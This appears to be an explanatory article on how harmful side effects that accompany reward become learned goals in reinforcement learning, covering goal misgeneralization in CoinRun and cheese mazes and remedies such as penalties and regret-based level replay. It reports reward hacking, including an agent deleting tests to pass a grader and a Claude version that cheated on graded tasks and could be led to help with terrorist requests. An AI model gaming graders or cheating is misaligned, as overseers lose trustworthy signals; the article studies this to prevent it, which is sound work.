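# Keeping harmful side effects from predicting reward in AI training

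## How a side effect that accompanies reward can become a goal

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. An agent (a game-playing program, a robot, a language model that writes code) acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task. According to *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's tutorial on the subject, an agent learns to repeat behavior that earns reward and drop behavior that earns punishment. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network after each batch of episodes so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more probable.

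Training can also reinforce actions that did nothing for the score. For example, a coding agent might fix a bug and, along the way, delete some files it mistakes for clutter. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* that the usual methods for training language-model agents reduce a multi-step episode to one number before updating the policy. The deletion therefore shares the credit for the fix. Scoring subtasks separately raised their results by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and made no clear difference on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. But they measured task success rather than damage, and a deletion inside a well-scored subtask would still share that subtask's credit.

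### Incidental and pursued harm

Incidental harm is damage an agent causes without aiming at it. Pursued harm is damage that has become one of the agent's goals, so the agent causes it even where it no longer helps the task. The two can look identical in training, where an agent that deletes files while fixing a bug may be doing either. The difference shows in a new situation, such as a project where the files are nowhere near the bug. An agent whose harm is incidental fixes the bug and stops, while one that pursues the harm also looks for the files to delete.

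Reward cannot distinguish a side effect from the intended goal when the two occur together, because it depends on what happened, not why. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrated this with a toy simulation in which an agent had two competing motives that earned equal reward in training but led to different behaviour in a new situation. Every training run looked the same from the outside. The motive that started out stronger came to dominate, so the agent behaved well in the new situation only in runs where the good motive started out stronger.

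A means to reward can also become a goal in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, but collecting a key earned nothing by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It is debatable whether the agent "wanted" keys or merely had a habit of walking to them, but if the keys had been users' files, the users would have lost them either way.

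Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This wrong goal is a proxy, which earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in new situations. The failure requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, which also depends largely on which goal the network learns more easily. Proxies often have the advantage because they involve simpler features or occur more often than the real objective. For example, "the files are gone" is a simpler and more frequent event than "the program now works". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that the danger is greatest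 when training rarely includes situations that separate the proxy from the true goal, because a policy that pursues the proxy then loses almost no reward.

Once an agent has such a goal, changing the reward may not remove it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. They then put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents still valued features of the first object after the second round of training, even though those features earned no reward in that round. The agents were small and used one type of network, with one training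 run each, but the result is still a reason to break the link between harm and reward early.

### The push towards a harmful act

The smallest model of the process has one choice. In each episode the agent does the harmful act with probability p and refrains with probability 1 − p. A single adjustable number, θ, sets this probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a higher θ means more harm. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind most current work on language models, moves θ in whichever direction raises average reward. The average reward is p times the reward with the harm plus (1 − p) times the reward without it, and p itself changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The push on θ is therefore

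**push = p(1 − p) × (average reward with the harm − average reward without it)**

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), a mathematical study of problems with a single choice, uses an episode-by-episode update rule that gives the same product on average. When the agent does the harm, which happens in a share p of episodes, the rule raises the harm's number by (1 − p) times the amount by which the reward exceeds some reference value. When the agent refrains, the rule lowers that number by p times the amount by which that episode's reward exceeds the reference value. Averaging over both cases cancels the reference value and leaves the product above, multiplied by the size of the training step.

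Suppose the agent causes the harm in half of its episodes, and those episodes earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the rest. The push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. With a step size of 1, that raises p from 0.50 to about 0.525, which is where the next update starts.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the harm caused the higher reward. It uses only the difference between two averages, which may be a coincidence. It multiplies this difference by p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An agent that never tries a harm therefore gets no push towards it, however much reward the harm would bring. If p has already reached 0.99, reversing the difference gives a downward push of 0.004, about 25 times weaker than the same reversal at p = 0.5. Brown and Young derived a similar factor in their equation for how quickly an agent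 comes to value an object.

For a yes-or-no act, the product is also the covariance between the harm and the reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) proved a more general version for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. When a trait can be read off the model's output, the change in its average level over a training step equals its covariance with the reinforcement each output receives. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection for one characteristic also changes others that accompany it. In a simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-and-answer pairs, a hidden quality alone determined the reward, yet the trait still rose when it tended to accompany quality and fell when it tended to accompany poor answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a further framework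 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Two remedies in numbers

Decorrelation means changing training so that a behaviour no longer predicts whether the agent earns reward. In the one-choice model, the aim is to close the 0.4 gap.

A penalty removes the push directly. If the trainer subtracts 0.4 whenever the harm occurs, episodes with and without the harm both earn 0.5. The trainer can instead reverse the payoffs in a share q of the tasks, so that the harm earns 0.5 and refraining earns 0.9 in those tasks. The average gap across all tasks is then 0.4(1 − q) − 0.4q, or 0.4(1 − 2q), which is zero at q = 0.5. The table keeps p at 0.5 throughout.

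| Training | Average reward with harm | Average reward without | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Penalty of 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Payoff reversed in 25% of tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Payoff reversed in 50% of tasks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Payoff reversed in 75% of tasks | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.05 |

The break-even point is one half only if the harm raises reward in ordinary tasks by as much as it lowers reward in reversed ones. If it raises reward by a in ordinary tasks and lowers it by b in reversed ones, the break-even point is q = a/(a + b), so fewer reversed tasks are needed when each one penalizes the harm more.

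Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint about which answer to choose, except in one set of runs without hints. Across the other runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so following the hints beats guessing when they are right more than 25% of the time. The results fit this rough calculation, although the model could presumably do some of the arithmetic. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the trained model's answers. When hints were right half the time or more, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint. Training data with equal numbers of right and wrong hints might therefore have looked balanced to someone checking it, even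 though the model learned to follow the hints.

The averages in the table describe the agent's incentives only if it cannot tell the two kinds of task apart. If it can, it has in effect two separate choices, each with its own p. With half the tasks reversed, the push is +0.10 in tasks where harm raises reward and −0.10 in the others. Training then produces an agent that does harm in the first kind of task and refrains in the second. Its overall rate of harm in training is still about one half, the same as for an agent that treats all the tasks alike, so measuring only the overall rate would not distinguish the two agents.

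*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* calls the result a conditional policy and says it depends partly on how easily the agent can distinguish its training environments. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a case from August 2026. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, so cheating was often the way to score. The model cheated on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a prompt about grading and put a visible grader in the environment, they could get it to help with such requests too. But in earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code made it behave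 badly in general. The one-choice formula cannot predict whether an agent will behave differently across tasks, or which tasks it will treat differently.

### Why the harm accompanies the reward

The same gap of 0.4 can have three quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

A harmful side effect may accompany reward without helping to earn it. For example, the leftover files in every training project might sit in the folder that contains the bug. When the agent finds the folder, it usually fixes the bug and also deletes the files; when it doesn't find the folder, it does neither. Deletion then predicts reward although it contributes nothing. In this case, varying the projects is enough to solve the problem. If the trainer scatters the leftover files at random, the agent will fix bugs as often without deleting anything as with a deletion, so deletion will stop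 predicting reward. Nobody has to recognise the deletion as harmful or penalise it, because it never helped the agent earn reward. But the variation has to separate the side effect from the reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents played endlessly varied game levels and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end.

In other cases, the harm helps to earn the reward. For example, deleting files might make the tests run faster, so that more episodes finish before the time limit. Scattering the files would not help, because deleting them saves time wherever they are, and neither would adding new projects, because deletion would save time there too. The trainer has to remove the advantage of deleting files, either with a penalty at least as large as the benefit or with tasks in which a later step needs the missing files.

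The grader may also reward the harm by mistake. If it checks only that no test fails, an agent can satisfy it by deleting the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Geodesic modelled an agent that could work honestly, solving 80% of its tasks for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always worked, for a reward of 1. When the agent was equally likely to do either at the start, it learned to hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the agent first learned to work honestly, but it switched to the hack with enough further training. Training on more varied tasks with the same faulty grader only repeats the mistake, so the obvious remedy is to repair the grader. A penalty can also help, but only where some other check catches the hack. If that check catches half the cases, and the hack earns 0.4 more than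 honest work on average, the penalty must be 0.8 to cancel the difference.

Repairing the grader does not help when the harm is a bystander, meaning that it accompanies a high score without contributing to it. Soubki and colleagues stress that unrewarded traits can spread even when the reward measures exactly what the designers intended. Rerunning the same episodes with the harmful act blocked can distinguish the three cases. If the score stays the same, the harm was a bystander. If the score falls, someone has to check the work. Worse or unfinished work means the harmful act was helping to do the task, while equally good work means the grader was wrongly rewarding the act.

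### Indifference and avoidance

Closing the gap removes the push towards the harm but does not create a push away from it. In the one-choice model, an agent that deletes files in half its episodes when the correlation reaches zero will continue to do so at the same rate. To make it avoid the harm, training has to make the correlation negative, as in the rows of the table with a penalty of 0.6 or a reversal in 75% of tasks. Even then, the factor p(1 − p) weakens the push as the harm becomes rarer, so the last few cases take the longest to eliminate.

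Soubki and colleagues saw roughly this pattern inside a language model. They tracked 15 internal features (patterns of activity in the network) while training the model on school math problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally weakened. The five features with almost no correlation stayed close to their starting levels overall, though some moved temporarily.

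Indifference is less stable than the two-option formula suggests, because real agents also fail. Suppose an agent fails in 70% of episodes, succeeds with the harm in 20% and succeeds without it in 10%. Either kind of success gets a reward of 1, and failure gets 0. In Geodesic's version of the formula, the push on each outcome is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0.3, so the push is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the harmful success and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the harmless one. Training therefore widens the harmful route's lead even though both successful routes get the same reward. Harm also still correlates with reward, since every harmful episode is rewarded but only one in eight harmless episodes is. Chance can have a similar effect. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that were equally likely to take either of two equally good routes at the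 start often drifted to one of them, depending on which they happened to try first. Zero correlation is therefore a weak target for a serious harm.

### Four methods

Penalties reduce the reward when the agent causes damage. Soubki and colleagues suggest the simplest form, the task reward minus a constant times a score for the unwanted trait. If the constant is large enough, the agent learns to avoid the harm and not just to be indifferent to it, but someone has to be able to identify and measure the harm.

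Counterexamples are training cases in which the harm, or the proxy goal, does not lead to reward. They can work even against a harm that is useful elsewhere, provided the agent does not learn to recognise them.

A data mixture is the proportion of each kind of example or task in training. Changing the mixture can dilute the episodes in which harm leads to reward, or add episodes that reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added realistic situations that test traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...*, these situations made up only a small share of the training data, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

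Varied environments change the layout, objects and tasks between episodes, so that a coincidence in one episode does not hold in all of them. This method requires the least knowledge from the designer, who need not have noticed the coincidence, but it may have a drawback. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking, in which the agent chooses actions by working out what the grader will reward.

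## CoinRun: moving the coin in 2% of levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or takes more than 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, which vary widely in difficulty, so an agent cannot rely on memorized routes.

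In 2022 Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to study goals. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with 10 points for collecting the coin and no other reward. They always put the coin at the right-hand end in training, then placed it at random in the test levels. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same in all ten training runs, each with a different random seed. Shah, Varma and colleagues got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their *coinrun videos* show agents heading for the end of the level, where the game eventually times out with no reward.

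### What happened as more coins moved

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. They counted lost skill separately from a wrong goal. An agent showed lost skill if, in levels like those it had trained on, it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. It showed a wrong goal if it missed a randomly placed coin and carried on to the end. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers estimated its failure rate by working out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end failed somewhat less often than that.

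The paper describes goal generalization as "greatly improved" when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more randomization helped further. That does not mean 2% removed the failure. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first public version of the work, covered shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, and the chart in the 2022 version runs to 20%. Both versions plot the results as curves without printing the failure rate for each share. A reader, adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, took the early chart to show that 2% cut wrong-goal failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that lost skill became more common as more coins moved, and suggested that these agents might have learned that going right was not enough but were not yet competent at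 anything more complicated.

Other experiments support the view that agents trained without moved coins mostly ignored the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested such an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The researchers thought the small difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They used a different comparison from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. However, jbkjr and Langosco examined the internal features of a CoinRun agent and thought it was sensitive to the coin in some way, though they could not say how.

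The agents seem to have learned to move in one direction rather than to reach a particular place. Their training method used two linked networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases. If the actor had learned to reach the place where the critic's estimates were highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back.

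### Why so few levels helped so much

In an ordinary level, going for the coin and going right lead to the same place, so both earn the same reward. In a level with a moved coin, going for the coin earns more. An agent that switches to going for the coin therefore loses no reward, however rare the moved coins are. In the earlier break-even formula, a/(a + b), a is what the unwanted behaviour gains in ordinary tasks. Here a is zero, so the break-even share of counterexamples is zero too.

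Levels with a moved coin have only a tiny effect on the average score, though. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin picks up 55.5% of moved coins by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did, and an agent that seeks the coin gets all of them. Ignoring the coin then loses 44.5% of the reward in 2% of levels, or 0.9% overall. But the network receives an image of the level, and a coin in the middle appears only in levels where ignoring it reduces the expected reward, so experience from ordinary levels need not cancel what the agent learns from those images. The share of moved coins mainly determines how often the agent gets that experience, and 2% is still a lot in a long training run. If each attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, so at least about 4,000 would have had a moved coin. Accidental pickups also help, because they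 bring reward in the middle of a level before the agent has learned to look for it there.

A harm that earns reward in most tasks is much harder to remove. In the earlier example, deleting files raises a coding agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. Here, that effect is reversed in 2% of tasks. The table shows both cases on a scale where full reward is 1.

| Extra reward from the unwanted behaviour | In 98% of tasks | In the other 2% | Average |
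|---|---|---|---|
| Going right and ignoring the coin | 0 | −0.445 | −0.009 |
| Deleting files | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.384 |

Training still pushes towards deletion with 96% of its original strength. For the reversed tasks to cancel this push while making up only 2% of the total, a deletion in them would have to lower the score by 49 times as much as it raises it elsewhere. That is 19.6 points, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

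In CoinRun, it is also harmless for an agent to learn to tell the two kinds of task apart, because an agent that goes for a coin in the middle when there is one, and otherwise goes right, does what its designers want.

### Variation that separates the proxy from the goal

The original training levels already differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty. This variation gave the agents skills that carried over to new levels, but it did not affect which goal they used those skills for. Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as it can. Ordinary CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing, so adding more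 of them would not help. A level with a moved coin is distinguishing, because an agent can reach the right-hand end and still miss the reward.

Moving the coin a short distance from the end of the level can be enough if it happens often. In one version, Shah and colleagues placed the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level with equal probability, so it was away from the end about two-thirds of the time. Agents trained this way went for coins anywhere in the level.

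Agents trained in mazes needed more variation in the goal's position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. According to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which analysed one of these agents, a size of n means the top right n × n squares of a 25 × 25 game grid. Agents trained with larger regions scored better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large", which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

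The maze result is less surprising if the agent can swap one proxy for a slightly broader one. With a region of size 5, the cheese is usually not in the corner itself, so the rule "go to the corner" fails in most training mazes, but "go to the top right area, then find the cheese" works in all of them. This could also explain why a narrow band of positions was enough in CoinRun. A character crossing a CoinRun level from left to right passes fairly close to the coin wherever it is, whereas a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may never come near the cheese. *Minimax Regret* aside, the pattern is not unique to this experiment, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also reports wrong goals in mazes where counterexamples were rare but present.

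The same thing could happen with a coding agent. Suppose the leftover files in its training projects all start out in the folder with the bug, and the trainer then moves them to neighbouring folders. The agent could still learn to clear out everything near the bug. Scattering the files across the whole project would rule out that habit as well.

### Colour or shape

A proxy can also be a colour rather than a location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze, so the colour and shape always appeared together. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only path to the gem passed through the line).

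Later work suggests that this apparent preference for colour depends on incidental details. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's image to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent receives made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to fix this and trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. Most of the first 100 still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and each agent seems to have learned, more or less arbitrarily, to spot the goal through one of those colour channels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one capable agent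 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

In Brown and Young's 2026 mazes, by contrast, agents generally relied more on shape than colour. When training never separates two features, the image format, the network and luck can all affect which one an agent follows. We may therefore learn little about one agent by testing another, even if both were trained by the same procedure.

### Repairing the goal after training

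If training did not include moved coins, it might still be possible to catch the problem later. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. Help improved the first agent's results, but asking when it was uncertain or when the scene looked unusual worked no better than asking at random moments. An agent that asked when uncertain did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

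To find out why, the researchers trained a controller on the test levels to decide when to call for help. Given the raw image, the controller called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the first agent's internal features, it called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues concluded that those features did not represent the coin. If so, a monitor that reads them is unlikely to detect that the coin has moved.

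Armstrong and colleagues had more success with a proprietary method called ACE. It compared training scenes to unrewarded scenes from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced getting the coin and getting to the right as candidate goals. A person could then choose between them by looking at a sample image of each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The method still needs levels that separate the two goals, but it uses a human judgement instead of rewards from those levels.

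### How far the 2% result carries

These networks were small by current standards. The maze agents had 3.5 million parameters, and each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The proxy was also harmless, and the researchers knew to move the coin because they knew what the proxy was. Someone training a coding agent may not have noticed that deletion accompanies success.

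The timing of the moved coins may also matter. In the CoinRun experiments, they were part of the training mix. Brown and Young found that when an agent's first and second goals shared a feature, it valued the second goal's other feature much less than it would have otherwise. An agent that has already learned to go right, and still earns reward that way in 98% of levels, might be similarly slow to learn about the coin, though this extrapolates from results with coloured shapes.

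Finally, the reward was correct even in the unusual levels, because collecting the coin earned 10 points wherever it was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also assumes that the reward is correct in such rare cases, and warns that real reward functions may go wrong there. A task in which a later step needs the deleted files is a counterexample only if the grader checks that step. If it doesn't, an agent that deletes the files still gets full marks, and the task reinforces the deletion it was meant to discourage.

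## Cheese mazes: how rare a counterexample can be

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin moved in either none of the CoinRun levels or at least 2% of them, so their results don't show how rare counterexamples can be and still affect what an agent learns. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this question in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, training agents in small mazes where counterexamples made up anywhere from one level in ten to one in 100,000. They also proved two theorems about what training can guarantee when counterexamples are rare, and tested methods that find the rare levels and replay them.

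### Two theorems

The theorems concern an agent that trains on one mix of levels and is then deployed on another. They use a stricter definition of a distinguishing level than the earlier one. At least one policy that is ideal for the proxy goal must fall short of the best possible reward by more than a set amount, C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

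Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the researchers assume only that it finds one whose average reward is within a tolerance ε (epsilon) of the best possible. If ε is 0.01 and the best possible average reward is 0.95, training could produce any policy that averages at least 0.94.

Theorem 1 applies to ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, when the reward for a level always lies between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best average reward there by more than β × C. The proof constructs a policy that loses no reward by pursuing the proxy in non-distinguishing levels, and that pursues it in distinguishing levels in a way that loses more than C but at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

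Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes, so α = 0.01. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, even if it ignores the cheese in every other maze. In the researchers' mazes, each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%, so a mouse that always found the cheese but took ten extra steps would lose about as much and look equally good in training. If the cheese were never in the corner in deployment, the mouse that always goes there could lose all its reward, while the slow mouse would still lose about 0.01.

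This is consistent with the earlier break-even calculation, in which even the rarest counterexample favours the true goal if the proxy gains nothing elsewhere. The best policy still goes for the cheese, but its advantage shrinks in proportion to α, so training that stops slightly short of the best policy may never gain it.

Theorem 1 shows only that this failure is possible. Many other policies within the tolerance do look for the cheese, and the theorem does not establish which policy a neural network is likely to learn. An α above ε does not guarantee safety, either. If the proxy policy scores only 0.3 lower in each distinguishing level, it stays within a tolerance of 0.01 until α passes 3.3%. Nobody can measure ε directly from a real training run, so finding the threshold takes experiments.

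Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned in the same level. Minimax training aims to minimize a policy's regret on its worst mix of levels. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible on any deployment mix.

The agent's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret, because the deployment mix is one of the mixes that the worst case covers. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that can see the whole of each level can act optimally in all of them. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in deployment. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

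Neither α nor the proxy appears in this proof, so the guarantee covers proxies that nobody has thought of. Even if only one training maze in 100 has the cheese outside the corner, the mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret close to 1 in those mazes, which is about 100 times the tolerance of 0.01.

### How many counterexamples ordinary training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of three games by Langosco and colleagues. Each level is a 13 × 13 grid with walls in about a quarter of the squares, and the mouse has at most 128 steps.

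- **Cheese in the Corner:** The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. Ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner, and counterexamples have it anywhere in the maze.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** The cheese normally sits on a dish, which can be anywhere. In counterexamples the two are usually apart, and going to the dish ends the episode without reward.
- **Keys and Chests:** As in the original game, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, here 1 point each. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and counterexamples have 10 keys and 3 chests.

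The researchers varied α, the share of counterexamples among training levels, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the counterexample generator. They first used domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. Agents needed counterexamples in about 10% of training levels to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and in about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, they still did well in ordinary levels, but in counterexamples they went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

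Even a 1% share gives the agent many counterexamples. A run of 200 million steps, with 128 steps in each level, covers about 1.6 million levels, and 1% of those is roughly 16,000. That was not enough for the agent to reliably find the cheese in Cheese in the Corner, although moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, perhaps as few as 4,000, made a large difference. The comparison is loose because the games differ and a large improvement is easier to achieve than reliable success. Accidental rewards, which are probably more common in CoinRun, may also explain part of the gap.

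The threshold also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. The agents receive each maze as a stack of grids that mark the positions of different objects. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers included the dish's grid six times and the cheese's grid once, to make the dish easier to learn. With only one copy of the dish's grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares, and adding copies made it much more prone to failure. The 1% threshold is therefore partly a result of using six copies.

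Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped going for the dish after the first 200 million steps. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained agents in an empty room, placing the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. Even with this many counterexamples, the agents first learned to move up and left regardless of where the cheese was. Most then learned to pass through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route to the corner, and only later to go straight to it. Stopping training too early would have produced an agent that headed for the corner.

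Elliott and colleagues explain these stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. A simple policy with higher regret can win at first, until the agent has seen enough episodes for the regret to outweigh the simplicity. In their theory, the switch comes after n episodes, where

**n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)**

Making counterexamples ten times rarer makes the difference in regret about ten times smaller, so the agent needs slightly more than ten times as many episodes to switch. The theory describes an idealized learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still an open problem. But the researchers' estimate of complexity rose at each stage, from about 28 to 126 to 329.

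### Finding rare levels by their regret

A trainer who knows the proxy can add more counterexamples. Ranking levels by regret can find them even when the proxy is unknown. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is near zero in ordinary levels and high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the counterexamples rank at the top.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) uses this idea to choose training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version introduced in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), with a store of 4,096 levels. It works as follows:

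1. In about two-thirds of rounds, a program generates 256 new levels from the usual mix. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each.
2. The program adds the levels with the highest regret to the store and discards those with the lowest.
3. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store. The program mostly picks levels with high regret, but also gives some weight to levels it has not checked recently. It updates its estimates after each round.

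The agent does not learn from the new levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* argues that learning from random levels can pull the agent away from the policies with the lowest worst-case regret and towards policies that do well in typical levels.

Once the agent learns to find the cheese in a stored level, its regret there falls and another level can replace that one. The share of counterexamples therefore adjusts to what the agent still gets wrong.

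PLR can only replay levels it has already generated. At a rate of one counterexample per 100,000 levels, it would generate only about 30 counterexamples in a run of 200 million training steps. A second method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), also edits levels after each training round. It makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just played, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels and stores those with high regret. ACCEL can thus turn one counterexample into many, but in the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn other levels into counterexamples.

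Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. The practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved in that level, then subtracts the agent's current average. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best score exactly, by finding the shortest path in the cheese games and checking 21,600 sequences of keys and chests in Keys and Chests. Exact calculation is rarely possible outside toy games, but it shows what a better estimate could achieve.

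| Game | Counterexamples needed with random levels | Results when choosing levels by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most versions beat random levels below 0.1% |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than random levels with estimated regret |

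ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share of counterexamples above zero, down to one level in 100,000. In the cheese games, that smallest share comes to about 16 counterexamples among all the new levels the program generated in a run. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust combination overall. Some agents also had blind spots, positions where they did not go for the cheese.

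Choosing levels by regret roughly doubled the time each run took, because the agent also had to play levels without learning from them. The extra time alone does not explain the improvement, because in Cheese on a Dish, at shares below 0.1%, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did less to prevent the failure than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

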